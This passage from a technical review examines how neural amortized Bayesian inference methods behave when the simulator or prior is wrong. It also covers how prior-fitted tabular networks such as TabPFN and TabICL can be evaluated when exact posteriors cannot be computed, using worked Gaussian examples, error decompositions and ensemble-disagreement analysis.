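More generally, the test misses any change that leaves the distribution of the summaries the same. Schmitt and colleagues give the example of a simulator that draws two observations with variance 2, while the real variances are 1 and 3. The average has variance 1 in both cases, so a test based on it cannot detect the difference.

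With few real datasets, the test can also miss changes that do affect the summaries. Schmitt and colleagues applied it to an epidemic model and early COVID-19 case numbers from Germany. The observed distance was well below the alarm level, so they conclude that the model is well specified for that period. But they had only one observed time series, and in their own power analysis with one series, the test caught a model without intervention effects 99.8% of the time, one without reporting effects 79% of the time and one without undetected carriers 63% of the time. With five series, it caught nearly all of them.

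Schmitt and colleagues also propose the distance as a stand-in for the unknown posterior error. It ranked the four reaction-time cases correctly but was less reliable in an experiment on handwriting, where networks trained on the digits 0 to 4 had to recover 20 style parameters from an image and its digit label. Extreme styles gave a distance of 0.17 and an error of 0.90 relative to the true parameters. The unseen digit 9 gave a larger distance, 2.47, but a smaller error, 0.69. Both distances were well above the 0.03 for familiar images, so both cases could be detected, but the size of the distance did not show which estimates were worse.

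### A tabular foundation model on the same benchmark

In 2025, Vetter and colleagues ran the Gaussian benchmark with fixed test data and gave the networks simulations from a wrong model, whereas Schmitt and colleagues had trained on one process and changed the test data. One of the networks was TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network trained in advance on a wide variety of synthetic tables. It takes simulated parameters and data as context, with no training on the simulator, and predicts the parameters one at a time, each given the ones before.

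With 100 simulations, both TabPFN and an ordinary posterior network became less accurate as the mismatch grew, but TabPFN was better over a wider range of mismatches. This may be because an ordinary network learns little from so few simulations, rather than because TabPFN is especially robust to a wrong simulator. On most standard tasks in the same paper, where the simulator is correct, TabPFN was also far ahead with 100 simulations.

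The C2ST reference in this study is the correct model's posterior, so even exact inference under the wrong model would score worse than the ideal 0.50. How much worse depends on the size of each dataset. With 100 observations, as in the version by Schmitt and colleagues, exact inference would score 0.58 with the prior centred on 3 in both dimensions, and about 0.73 with an assumed noise variance of 4 instead of 1. With a single observation, the wrong prior alone would give 0.93.

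A shortage of relevant training simulations probably adds to the damage from a wrong prior. A prior centred on 3 with variance 1 draws a negative value for a given mean about once in 740 simulations, so a set of 100 usually contains none. Half the test datasets have a negative true value for that mean, so the network has to extrapolate to them.

### Modelling the discrepancy

Ward and colleagues try to recover the true parameter by undoing the mismatch before estimating it. They assume that some error process turned a clean simulated summary $x$ into the observed summary $y$, which gives

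$$p(\theta\mid y)=\int p(\theta\mid x)\,p(x\mid y)\,dx.$$

An MCMC sampler draws clean summaries that could plausibly have given rise to $y$. The trained network returns a posterior for each of them, and the method averages these posteriors. The error model assumes that each summary is equally likely to be almost exactly right or to be wrong by an amount drawn from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. The sampler also estimates the probability that each summary is wrong, which can help a scientist find the fault. In an epidemic example where weekend cases were reported late, it identified the day-to-day correlation of the case numbers as wrong.

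Two of the test tasks are simple enough that we can calculate what exact Bayes would have scored. In the single-mean task, the summaries are the mean and variance of 100 observations, and the simulator uses a variance of 1 when the real variance is 2. In the ten-mean task, there is one observation of each mean, and the simulator uses a noise variance of 0.1 when the real noise variance is 0.2. The table gives squared errors against the true parameters, divided by the prior variance. The last two rows are calculated from the task definitions.

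| Method | Single mean | Ten means |
|---|---|---|
| Standard posterior network | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Network trained on simulations with the error model added | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Averaging over clean summaries | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Exact Bayes, wrong simulator | 0.0008 | 0.75 |
| Exact Bayes, correct noise | 0.0008 | 0.67 |

Averaging over clean summaries had a different effect in each task. In the single-mean task, the wrong variance hardly affects exact Bayes, because the sample variance contains no information about the mean. The standard network's error was about 200 times that of exact Bayes, so nearly all of it came from extrapolation. Averaging removed most of this error, but the remaining error was still about 25 times that of exact Bayes with the same wrong simulator.

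In the ten-mean task, the standard network's error equals that of exact Bayes under the wrong simulator, which suggests that the network had little extrapolation error to remove. The robust methods did better than the standard network by moving away from that exact posterior and towards the answer for the correct noise. A benchmark that measured distance from the exact posterior under the wrong simulator would therefore have given them worse scores.

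When the simulator is right, the method's posteriors are slightly too wide and give the true parameters slightly less probability than the standard network's do. The method also requires an MCMC run for every dataset. Adding the error model to the training simulations avoids those runs, but the user then has to retrain the network to try a different error model.

A user can also learn the error model from data. The method for optical signals in the last section did this by learning a map from real signals to simulated ones. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, which matches summaries of real data to summaries of simulated data using real datasets with known true parameters. Few scientists have such datasets. Both approaches are meant to remove the mismatch from the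 data. If the simulator is already right, the correct map changes nothing, so any error in learning it makes the estimates worse.

### Summaries that resist the mismatch

Huang and colleagues also pursue the true parameter, but they change the summaries instead of correcting them afterwards. Write $h$ for the summary network. Their training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(\theta\mid h(x))\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(h(x),\,h(x_{\mathrm{obs}})\big).$$

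The first term rewards summaries that are informative about θ, and the second penalises summaries that make the observed data $x_{\mathrm{obs}}$ look unlike the simulations. In the sensor example, a network could do well on both terms by learning something like the median, which the stuck readings barely affect.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on a model of animal populations and a random process common in finance, contaminating 10% or 20% of the observed series. Their estimates were closer to the true parameters than those of the standard network or the method of Ward and colleagues. Without contamination, their estimates were about as accurate as the standard network's.

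The penalty does little harm only if λ is chosen well. If λ is too large, the summary network can minimise the penalty by returning the same summaries for every dataset, which makes the posterior equal the prior, as happened at λ = 1,000. Huang and colleagues chose λ using an extra dataset simulated at the true parameters. A user would not know those parameters, so the published results may be better than a user would get. The loss includes the observed data, so each new observed dataset requires retraining.

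Elsemüller and colleagues avoid the retraining by applying the penalty to a whole collection of real datasets. They also tested a version that trains a classifier to distinguish real summaries from simulated ones, and trains the summary network to make the classifier fail. Both versions helped when the simulator left out noise, but could fail when the prior was wrong.

The Gaussian example with four observations shows why. Suppose the prior is $N(0,1)$, the true θ is 5 and the observations average 5. The surprising average is correct evidence that the prior is wrong, and the exact posterior mean is 4. A summary network that has learned to make unusual datasets look ordinary might report an average of 2, giving an estimate of 1.6. Discarding surprising data is right when the data are faulty but not when the prior is wrong, and the penalty does not distinguish between these cases.

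The evidence on wrong priors is mixed. Huang and colleagues report a success with a prior that gave values at least as large as the true one a probability of only about 0.3%. Elsemüller and colleagues could not replicate the robustness to a shifted prior mean in a broader evaluation, and note that the original claim rested on a single observed dataset.

### Self-consistency on unlabelled data

Mishra and colleagues pursue the exact posterior under the assumed model, whether or not that model is right. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

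$$p(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\theta\mid x)},$$

and the left side does not contain θ. If we put the network's posterior $q(\theta\mid x)$ in the denominator, any variation of the ratio across values of θ is therefore a sign of error. The method draws several values of θ from $q$ and adds the variance of the log ratio to the ordinary training loss. For example, take one observation at 3 with unit noise and the prior $N(0,1)$. The exact posterior has mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. If the network returns the right mean but half the variance, the log ratio differs by 1 between θ = 1.5 and θ = 2.5.

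The calculation does not use the true θ, so it works on real, unlabelled data. Mishra and colleagues tried it on the ten-dimensional Gaussian test, where the standard network's posterior had collapsed for observations near 2. They trained a new network on 1,024 simulations plus 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3. Its posterior was close to the exact one even for observations far beyond 3. Even four unlabelled observations gave a clear improvement. Unlabelled data centred on 0, like the simulations, did not give this improvement.

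A network can match the exact posterior and still be far from the true parameter. The largest shift in the test placed the observations around 11, where the exact posterior has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. A network that matched this posterior perfectly would therefore estimate 5.5, almost eight standard deviations below 11.

Mishra and colleagues also compared their self-consistency method with the two alignment penalties and with training on noisy simulations, using a two-dimensional Gaussian with a wrong prior. Only self-consistency stayed close to the exact posterior. Using that posterior as the reference favours self-consistency, because the other methods do not aim at it. But if the other methods failed by falling back towards the prior, as the account of Elsemüller and colleagues predicts, they were also further from the truth.

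In theory, self-consistency costs nothing when the simulator is right, because the exact posterior minimises both parts of the loss. In practice it has three limitations:

- It requires a likelihood, which many simulators lack. A second network can estimate one, but the estimated posteriors were then less accurate, especially in their width. The added loss cannot correct this alone, because a posterior equal to the prior and a completely flat likelihood also satisfy it.
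- It can overlook a missing peak. If $q$ matches one of two separate peaks and never draws from the other, the ratio is constant across its draws and the added loss is zero. The ordinary loss still penalises the missing peak, but only on simulated data.
- Its benefits may not extend to every parameter on new data. Mishra and colleagues fitted a model of air traffic to data from 15 countries, with Stan as the reference. Adding unlabelled data from four countries cut the average bias in the effect of the previous year's traffic from 0.153 to 0.012, but the bias in the log of the noise level only fell from 0.215 to 0.207. With all 15 countries it fell to 0.002, but every test dataset had then been part of the training.

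## Judging an estimator when the posterior cannot be computed

Prior-data fitted networks for tables, such as TabPFN and TabICL, learn from priors whose posteriors nobody can compute. Their simulators usually draw a random structural causal model, a graph of variables in which each variable is a function of its parents plus noise. Some variables become the table's input columns, called features, and one becomes the label. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* that MCMC usually has to calculate the probability of a dataset under each candidate model.

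Hülskamp and colleagues give four reasons why computing the posterior is impractical. A sampler would have to average over every variable that does not appear in the table. Turning a variable into categories makes the likelihood discontinuous, so its gradients are useless to the sampler. Some simulators set the class boundaries from the whole table, so the rows are not independent given the model. The number of variables also changes from graph to graph.

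A tester can still measure the network's error on a simplified prior and compare independently trained networks on the real task. What we can infer about real tables from either result depends on what causes the error on those tables.

### Five sources of error

Write Π for the training prior, here a distribution over pairs of a task and a context size, and Π′ for the distribution of such pairs in real use. Let $R_{\Pi'}(q)$ be the network's average log loss in real use, and $H_{\Pi'}$ the average log loss of an oracle that knows each task's true label distribution. Hülskamp and colleagues prove that

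$$R_{\Pi'}(q)-H_{\Pi'}=\mathcal{P}+\lambda\,\big[\mathcal{A}+\mathcal{C}+\Gamma\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{O},$$

where λ is the share of real pairs that reweighting the training prior could produce.

- **Coverage error** $\mathcal{P}$ is the average KL divergence from a task's true label distribution to the closest one the prior can generate. If the prior contains only straight lines and the real relation is a curve, it is the error of the best line. It is never negative.
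- **Amortisation error** $\mathcal{A}$ is the network's distance from exact Bayes, averaged over the training prior. It is never negative.
- **Context error** $\mathcal{C}$ is the excess loss of exact Bayes itself with a finite context, averaged over the training prior. It is never negative and does not depend on the network.
- **Transport error** $\Gamma$ is the covariance, under the training prior, between how strongly real use favours a task and the network's excess loss on that task. It is negative if real use favours tasks that the network handles well.
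- **Off-support error** $\mathcal{O}$ applies to pairs the prior cannot produce, including context sizes outside the training range. It is the network's loss minus the loss of the closest task in the prior, so it is negative when the network generalises beyond its prior.

The Gaussian example shows how the terms combine. Each predictor forecasts a fifth observation from four, always with variance 1.2, and the prior moves from $N(0,1)$ to $N(3,1)$. Reweighting the old prior can produce the new one, so λ is 1 and only three terms remain. The table gives them in nats.

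| Predictor | Amortisation | Context | Transport | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes, training prior | 0 | 0.091 | 0.150 | 0.241 |
| Network multiplying by 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.091 | 0.038 | 0.134 |
| Network multiplying by 0.7 | 0.005 | 0.091 | 0.338 | 0.434 |

Transport error accounts for the whole difference between the two networks. Under the narrower test prior $N(0,0.25)$, the transport error of exact Bayes is −0.013, because values in real use are then more often near zero, where shrinking helps.

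On real tables, a tester can measure only the network's total log loss on labelled rows, which also includes the oracle's loss. On fresh simulated tables, the log loss contains the amortisation error, the context error and the noise in the labels. Separating amortisation from context error requires the exact posterior. Hülskamp and colleagues call measuring the other three terms an open problem, because those terms depend on the unknown distribution of real tasks. The split also assumes a smooth population of real tasks. A benchmark of 38 particular tables has probability zero under a continuous prior, so λ would be zero and the amortisation, context and transport terms would drop out.

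Simulated tables that resemble real ones are weak evidence that the prior-related errors are small. In *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network on each of 11 priors and tested the results on 16 real classification tasks. The average area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, ranged from 0.781 to 0.866. Resemblance explained only part of this range. Two priors built from real tables had similar summary statistics but scored 0.781 and 0.844, probably because the better one used randomly chosen columns as labels and so gave more varied tasks. A synthetic prior whose tables were among the least like real ones scored 0.846.

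### A small neural network as a stand-in

Hülskamp and colleagues measured amortisation error on a prior that keeps realistic tables but has a posterior that MCMC can approximate. They took features from TabICL's simulator, which have correlations and mixed column types, and replaced the simulator's labels with ones generated by a small neural network with four inputs, two hidden layers and random Gaussian weights. They also ran a version with plain Gaussian features, and trained TabICL networks from scratch for each version.

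The reference for each task pooled 24 MCMC chains, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 1,000 retained draws. Adding chains beyond about 12 hardly changed the reference's loss. The trained networks' loss was close to the reference's across context sizes from 4 to 4,096 rows, apart from the small gaps described earlier at rare context sizes.

One network trained on table sizes drawn uniformly up to 4,608 rows, and another on a distribution that favoured small tables. At 4,096 context rows, the first network's divergence from the reference was 5.5 times that of a single MCMC chain, and the second's was 11 times. Of 3.2 million training tables, the first network would have received only about 280 with contexts at least that long, and the second about 50.

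Rarity is not the whole explanation, though. At 64 rows the ratios were 1.7 and 3.0, so the second network was again further from the reference, even though it had trained on more than four times as many contexts of that size.

With 1,024 or more context rows, a tenth of the queries contributed over 80% of the divergence, and these lay near the boundary between the classes. The MCMC chains also disagreed most there, so part of the measured gap at any single query may come from the reference. A calibration check would have missed this divergence, because the network's calibration slope was within 0.03 of 1 for contexts of 64 rows or more. A slope of 1 means that a predictor is neither overconfident nor underconfident on average.

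Hülskamp and colleagues then multiplied Gaussian features by 1.5, 2 or 3 at test time. Like the earlier input shifts, this left the correct posterior for a given dataset unchanged, but the gap to MCMC grew with the multiplier at every context size from 64 up. This result matches the failures on linear regression and rules out the objection that those failures come from small transformers or overly simple tasks.

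In a regression version, the MCMC reference became unreliable on low-noise tasks with the largest contexts. The pooled chains were too spread out, and the network predicted better than they did. The gap between the network and the reference therefore shrank at large contexts partly because MCMC failed.

The experiment is evidence that a modern table network can closely approximate a hard posterior on familiar data. It is less informative about the full TabICL prior, which has up to 100 features and many ways of generating labels. It provides no information about coverage or off-support error, because the reference uses the training prior.

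### What disagreement can reveal

Without a reference, a tester can train several networks with different random seeds and different simulated data, then compare their predictions. Write $q_1,\dots,q_K$ for the networks' predictive distributions, $\bar q$ for their average and $p$ for the exact one. For any outcome $y$,

$$\frac1K\sum_k\log\frac{p(y)}{q_k(y)}-\log\frac{p(y)}{\bar q(y)}=\log\bar q(y)-\frac1K\sum_k\log q_k(y),$$

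because $\log p(y)$ cancels. Averaging over outcomes drawn from $p$ gives

$$\frac1K\sum_k\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_k)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar q)+\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\log\bar q(y)-\frac1K\sum_k\log q_k(y)\Big].$$

The logarithm is concave, so Δ is never negative, and it is zero only when the networks agree on every outcome possible under $p$. The left side, averaged over the training prior, is the networks' mean amortisation error. The first term on the right is the error that remains after averaging the networks, which Hülskamp and colleagues call shared, and Δ is the part that this averaging removes.

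We can measure the removable part without computing $p$, because the label of a simulated row is a draw from the exact predictive distribution given the row's context and query. The average log loss of the ensemble's members on simulated tables, minus the ensemble's own log loss on them, therefore estimates Δ.

On real data without labels, testers can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is also zero when the networks agree, but it weights outcomes by the networks' own probabilities instead of the exact ones. Suppose the exact probability of class 1 is 0.5 and two networks give the following answers.

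| Two networks' probabilities | Mean error (nats) | Shared part | Removable part | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.299 | 0.223 | 0.076 | 0.032 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |

The pair of networks that disagrees most averages to the exact answer, while the pair that agrees completely is far from it. Two networks that disagree cannot both be exact, but agreement does not show that either is accurate.

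More training does not quickly eliminate the disagreement. Hülskamp and colleagues found that the error due to limited training data fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of simulated tables. Disagreement also fell at first, but after about 10,000 tables, the share of predicted classes on which two small TabICL networks differed fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Larger networks disagreed somewhat less.

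Averaging networks removes this part of the error, but the gain is modest. Averaging eight full-size TabICL networks improved the log predictive density by 0.8% over their average member on 170 real classification tables. On a second benchmark, the ensemble beat its average member on all 38 classification tables and all 13 regression tables. In classification, it also beat the best single network chosen afterwards. In regression on the first benchmark, the best single network was very slightly ahead. Four networks gave about 85% of the benefit of eight. Sampling around one trained network's weights helped much less than training separate networks.

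On real tables, the gain from averaging no longer measures amortisation error alone, because it also depends on how real tasks relate to the prior. For the two networks that multiply the sample mean by 0.7 and 0.9, moving the prior mean of the test tasks from 0 to 3 raises the variance between their estimates from 0.0125 to 0.1025, which is a useful warning. Averaging them lowers the squared error from 0.66 to 0.56, the same as exact Bayes under the training prior. That error still includes a penalty of 0.36 for using the wrong prior, which the ensemble cannot reveal because both networks learned from that prior.

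Hülskamp and colleagues tested whether disagreement between networks can warn that a table is outside the training prior's range. They compared 30 tables within that range with 38 that had a shifted split or too many rows, columns or classes. The median Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.0011 nats in the first group and 0.0043 in the second. The networks chose different classes for 1.0% of rows in the first group and 2.2% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group also had many more features (a median of 152, versus 20 in the first), so some of the increase may reflect harder tables. The results support a tendency for disagreement to be higher across many out-of-range tables, but they don't show that it can reliably identify a single one.

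In other studies, disagreement within an ensemble has failed to reveal errors. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks trained on graph data barely disagreed when the inputs shifted, even though their errors grew. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, give a simpler case of an ensemble fitted to a rapidly oscillating curve. Regularisation led the networks to miss the same oscillations, so their predictions differed little where their shared error was large.

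### When the query is evidence too

A stand-in with a computable posterior is useful only if the tester computes the right posterior. In the earlier regressions, the input distribution cancelled out of Bayes' rule because the inputs carried no information about the weights. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, show that this cancellation usually fails for table priors, because one random graph generates both features and labels, which makes the query's features evidence about the task.

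For example, take two equally likely tasks. In the first, the feature is 0 in 80% of rows and the label is always 1. In the second, the feature is 0 in 20% of rows and the label is always 0. With an empty context and a query whose feature is 0, exact Bayes gives label 1 a probability of 0.8. A reference that updates only on the context gives 0.5. Measured against that reference, a perfect network would appear to have an error of 0.22 nats.

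In general, write $p_X(x)$ for the probability of the query's features under a task. The difference between the two predictions is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(p(y\mid x),\,p_X(x)\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_X(x)\big]},$$

where the covariance and the average are over the posterior given the context alone. In the example, this is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. It is zero when the prior draws the feature distribution and the labelling rule independently, a property that Kobialka and colleagues call separability.

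A TabICL network was trained on a prior with two clusters of points, one per class, whose centres came from 36 possible pairs. Given two labelled examples, its predictions followed the exact answer that uses the query's location. That location mattered most when both examples belonged to the same class, because it then helped to locate the other cluster. Comparing the predictions with a reference answer that ignored the query's location made the network's error look about 95 times as large as it was.

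MCMC users can avoid this by weighting each posterior draw by the probability of the query's features under that draw. The neural-network experiment did not need this correction because its label-generating weights were independent of the features. For the same reason, it could not test how well a network learns from the query, so a tester should also run a problem like the two-cluster one.

The difference normally vanishes as the context grows and the posterior settles on one task, but that task may be a poor one if the prior is wrong. Suppose the true features and labels are independent standard Gaussians, and the prior contains only two tasks. The first has the correct label distribution but centres the features on 2.45, and the second has the correct feature distribution but centres the labels on 2. The second has the smaller joint KL divergence, 2 nats compared with 3 for the first,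 so exact Bayes settles on it and predicts labels around 2 however much data it gets. The coverage error is zero because the prior contains the correct labelling rule, but the off-support error is 2 nats.

Dependence between features and labels also undermines some checks that need no reference. One check generates labels for chosen inputs, adds them to the context and tests whether a prediction stays the same on average. Kobialka and colleagues show that exact Bayesian predictions can drift under this procedure. The earlier check on the order of examples has the same weakness. In the two-task example, suppose one row has feature 0 and label 1, and another has feature 1 and label 1. The product of the exact predicted probabilities is 0.8 in that order and 0.2 in reverse. Kobialka and colleagues do not yet know whether the effect helps or harms widely used table networks.

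### A procedure for a real task

The tester first builds the closest tractable version of the training prior. This version should keep the real simulator's features, context sizes and noise where possible, and replace only the parts that make the posterior intractable. The tester then trains the same architecture on it and measures how far the trained estimator's output is from a checked reference, separately for each context size. The test datasets should resemble the real dataset. Parnell, Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second*, simulated 200,000 datasets for each study design and kept the 100 closest to the real data. The tester should then repeat the measurement with rescaled features, heavier tails and any other shift that seems plausible.

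The second step uses several networks trained on the full prior. The tester averages their predictions on simulated tables and takes the improvement in log loss as a measure of the removable error. On the real table, the tester compares the networks' disagreement with their disagreement on simulated tables of the same size, because disagreement varies with the number of rows and features. Unusually high disagreement is a reason to distrust the predictions, but low disagreement should not count as a pass. The summary-based test from the previous section can also warn that the data are unfamiliar, and labelled data from a later period could catch a reversal like the one in the weather experiment.

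Parnell and colleagues' study gives an idea of how well results on matched simulations carry over to real data, because its model has a likelihood, so MCMC could analyse the real data too. Ecologists use the model to estimate animals' diets from chemical traces in their tissue. On matched simulations with the usual error structures, the network's average error was 3% to 4% higher than that of MCMC, and its 95% intervals contained the true diet shares 96% to 97% of the time. In one design, heavy-tailed errors widened the gap in average error from 4% to 13%.

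In five of nine real-data examples, the network and MCMC agreed within five percentage points on nearly all diet shares. In the other four, only 58% to 67% of the shares were that close. The largest differences, up to 27 points, came from studies of geese and wolves, where the model fit the data poorly even with MCMC. For the geese, changing the model's error structure changed the MCMC answer as much as switching to the network did. Parnell and colleagues conclude that in such cases researchers should improve the model before trusting either answer.
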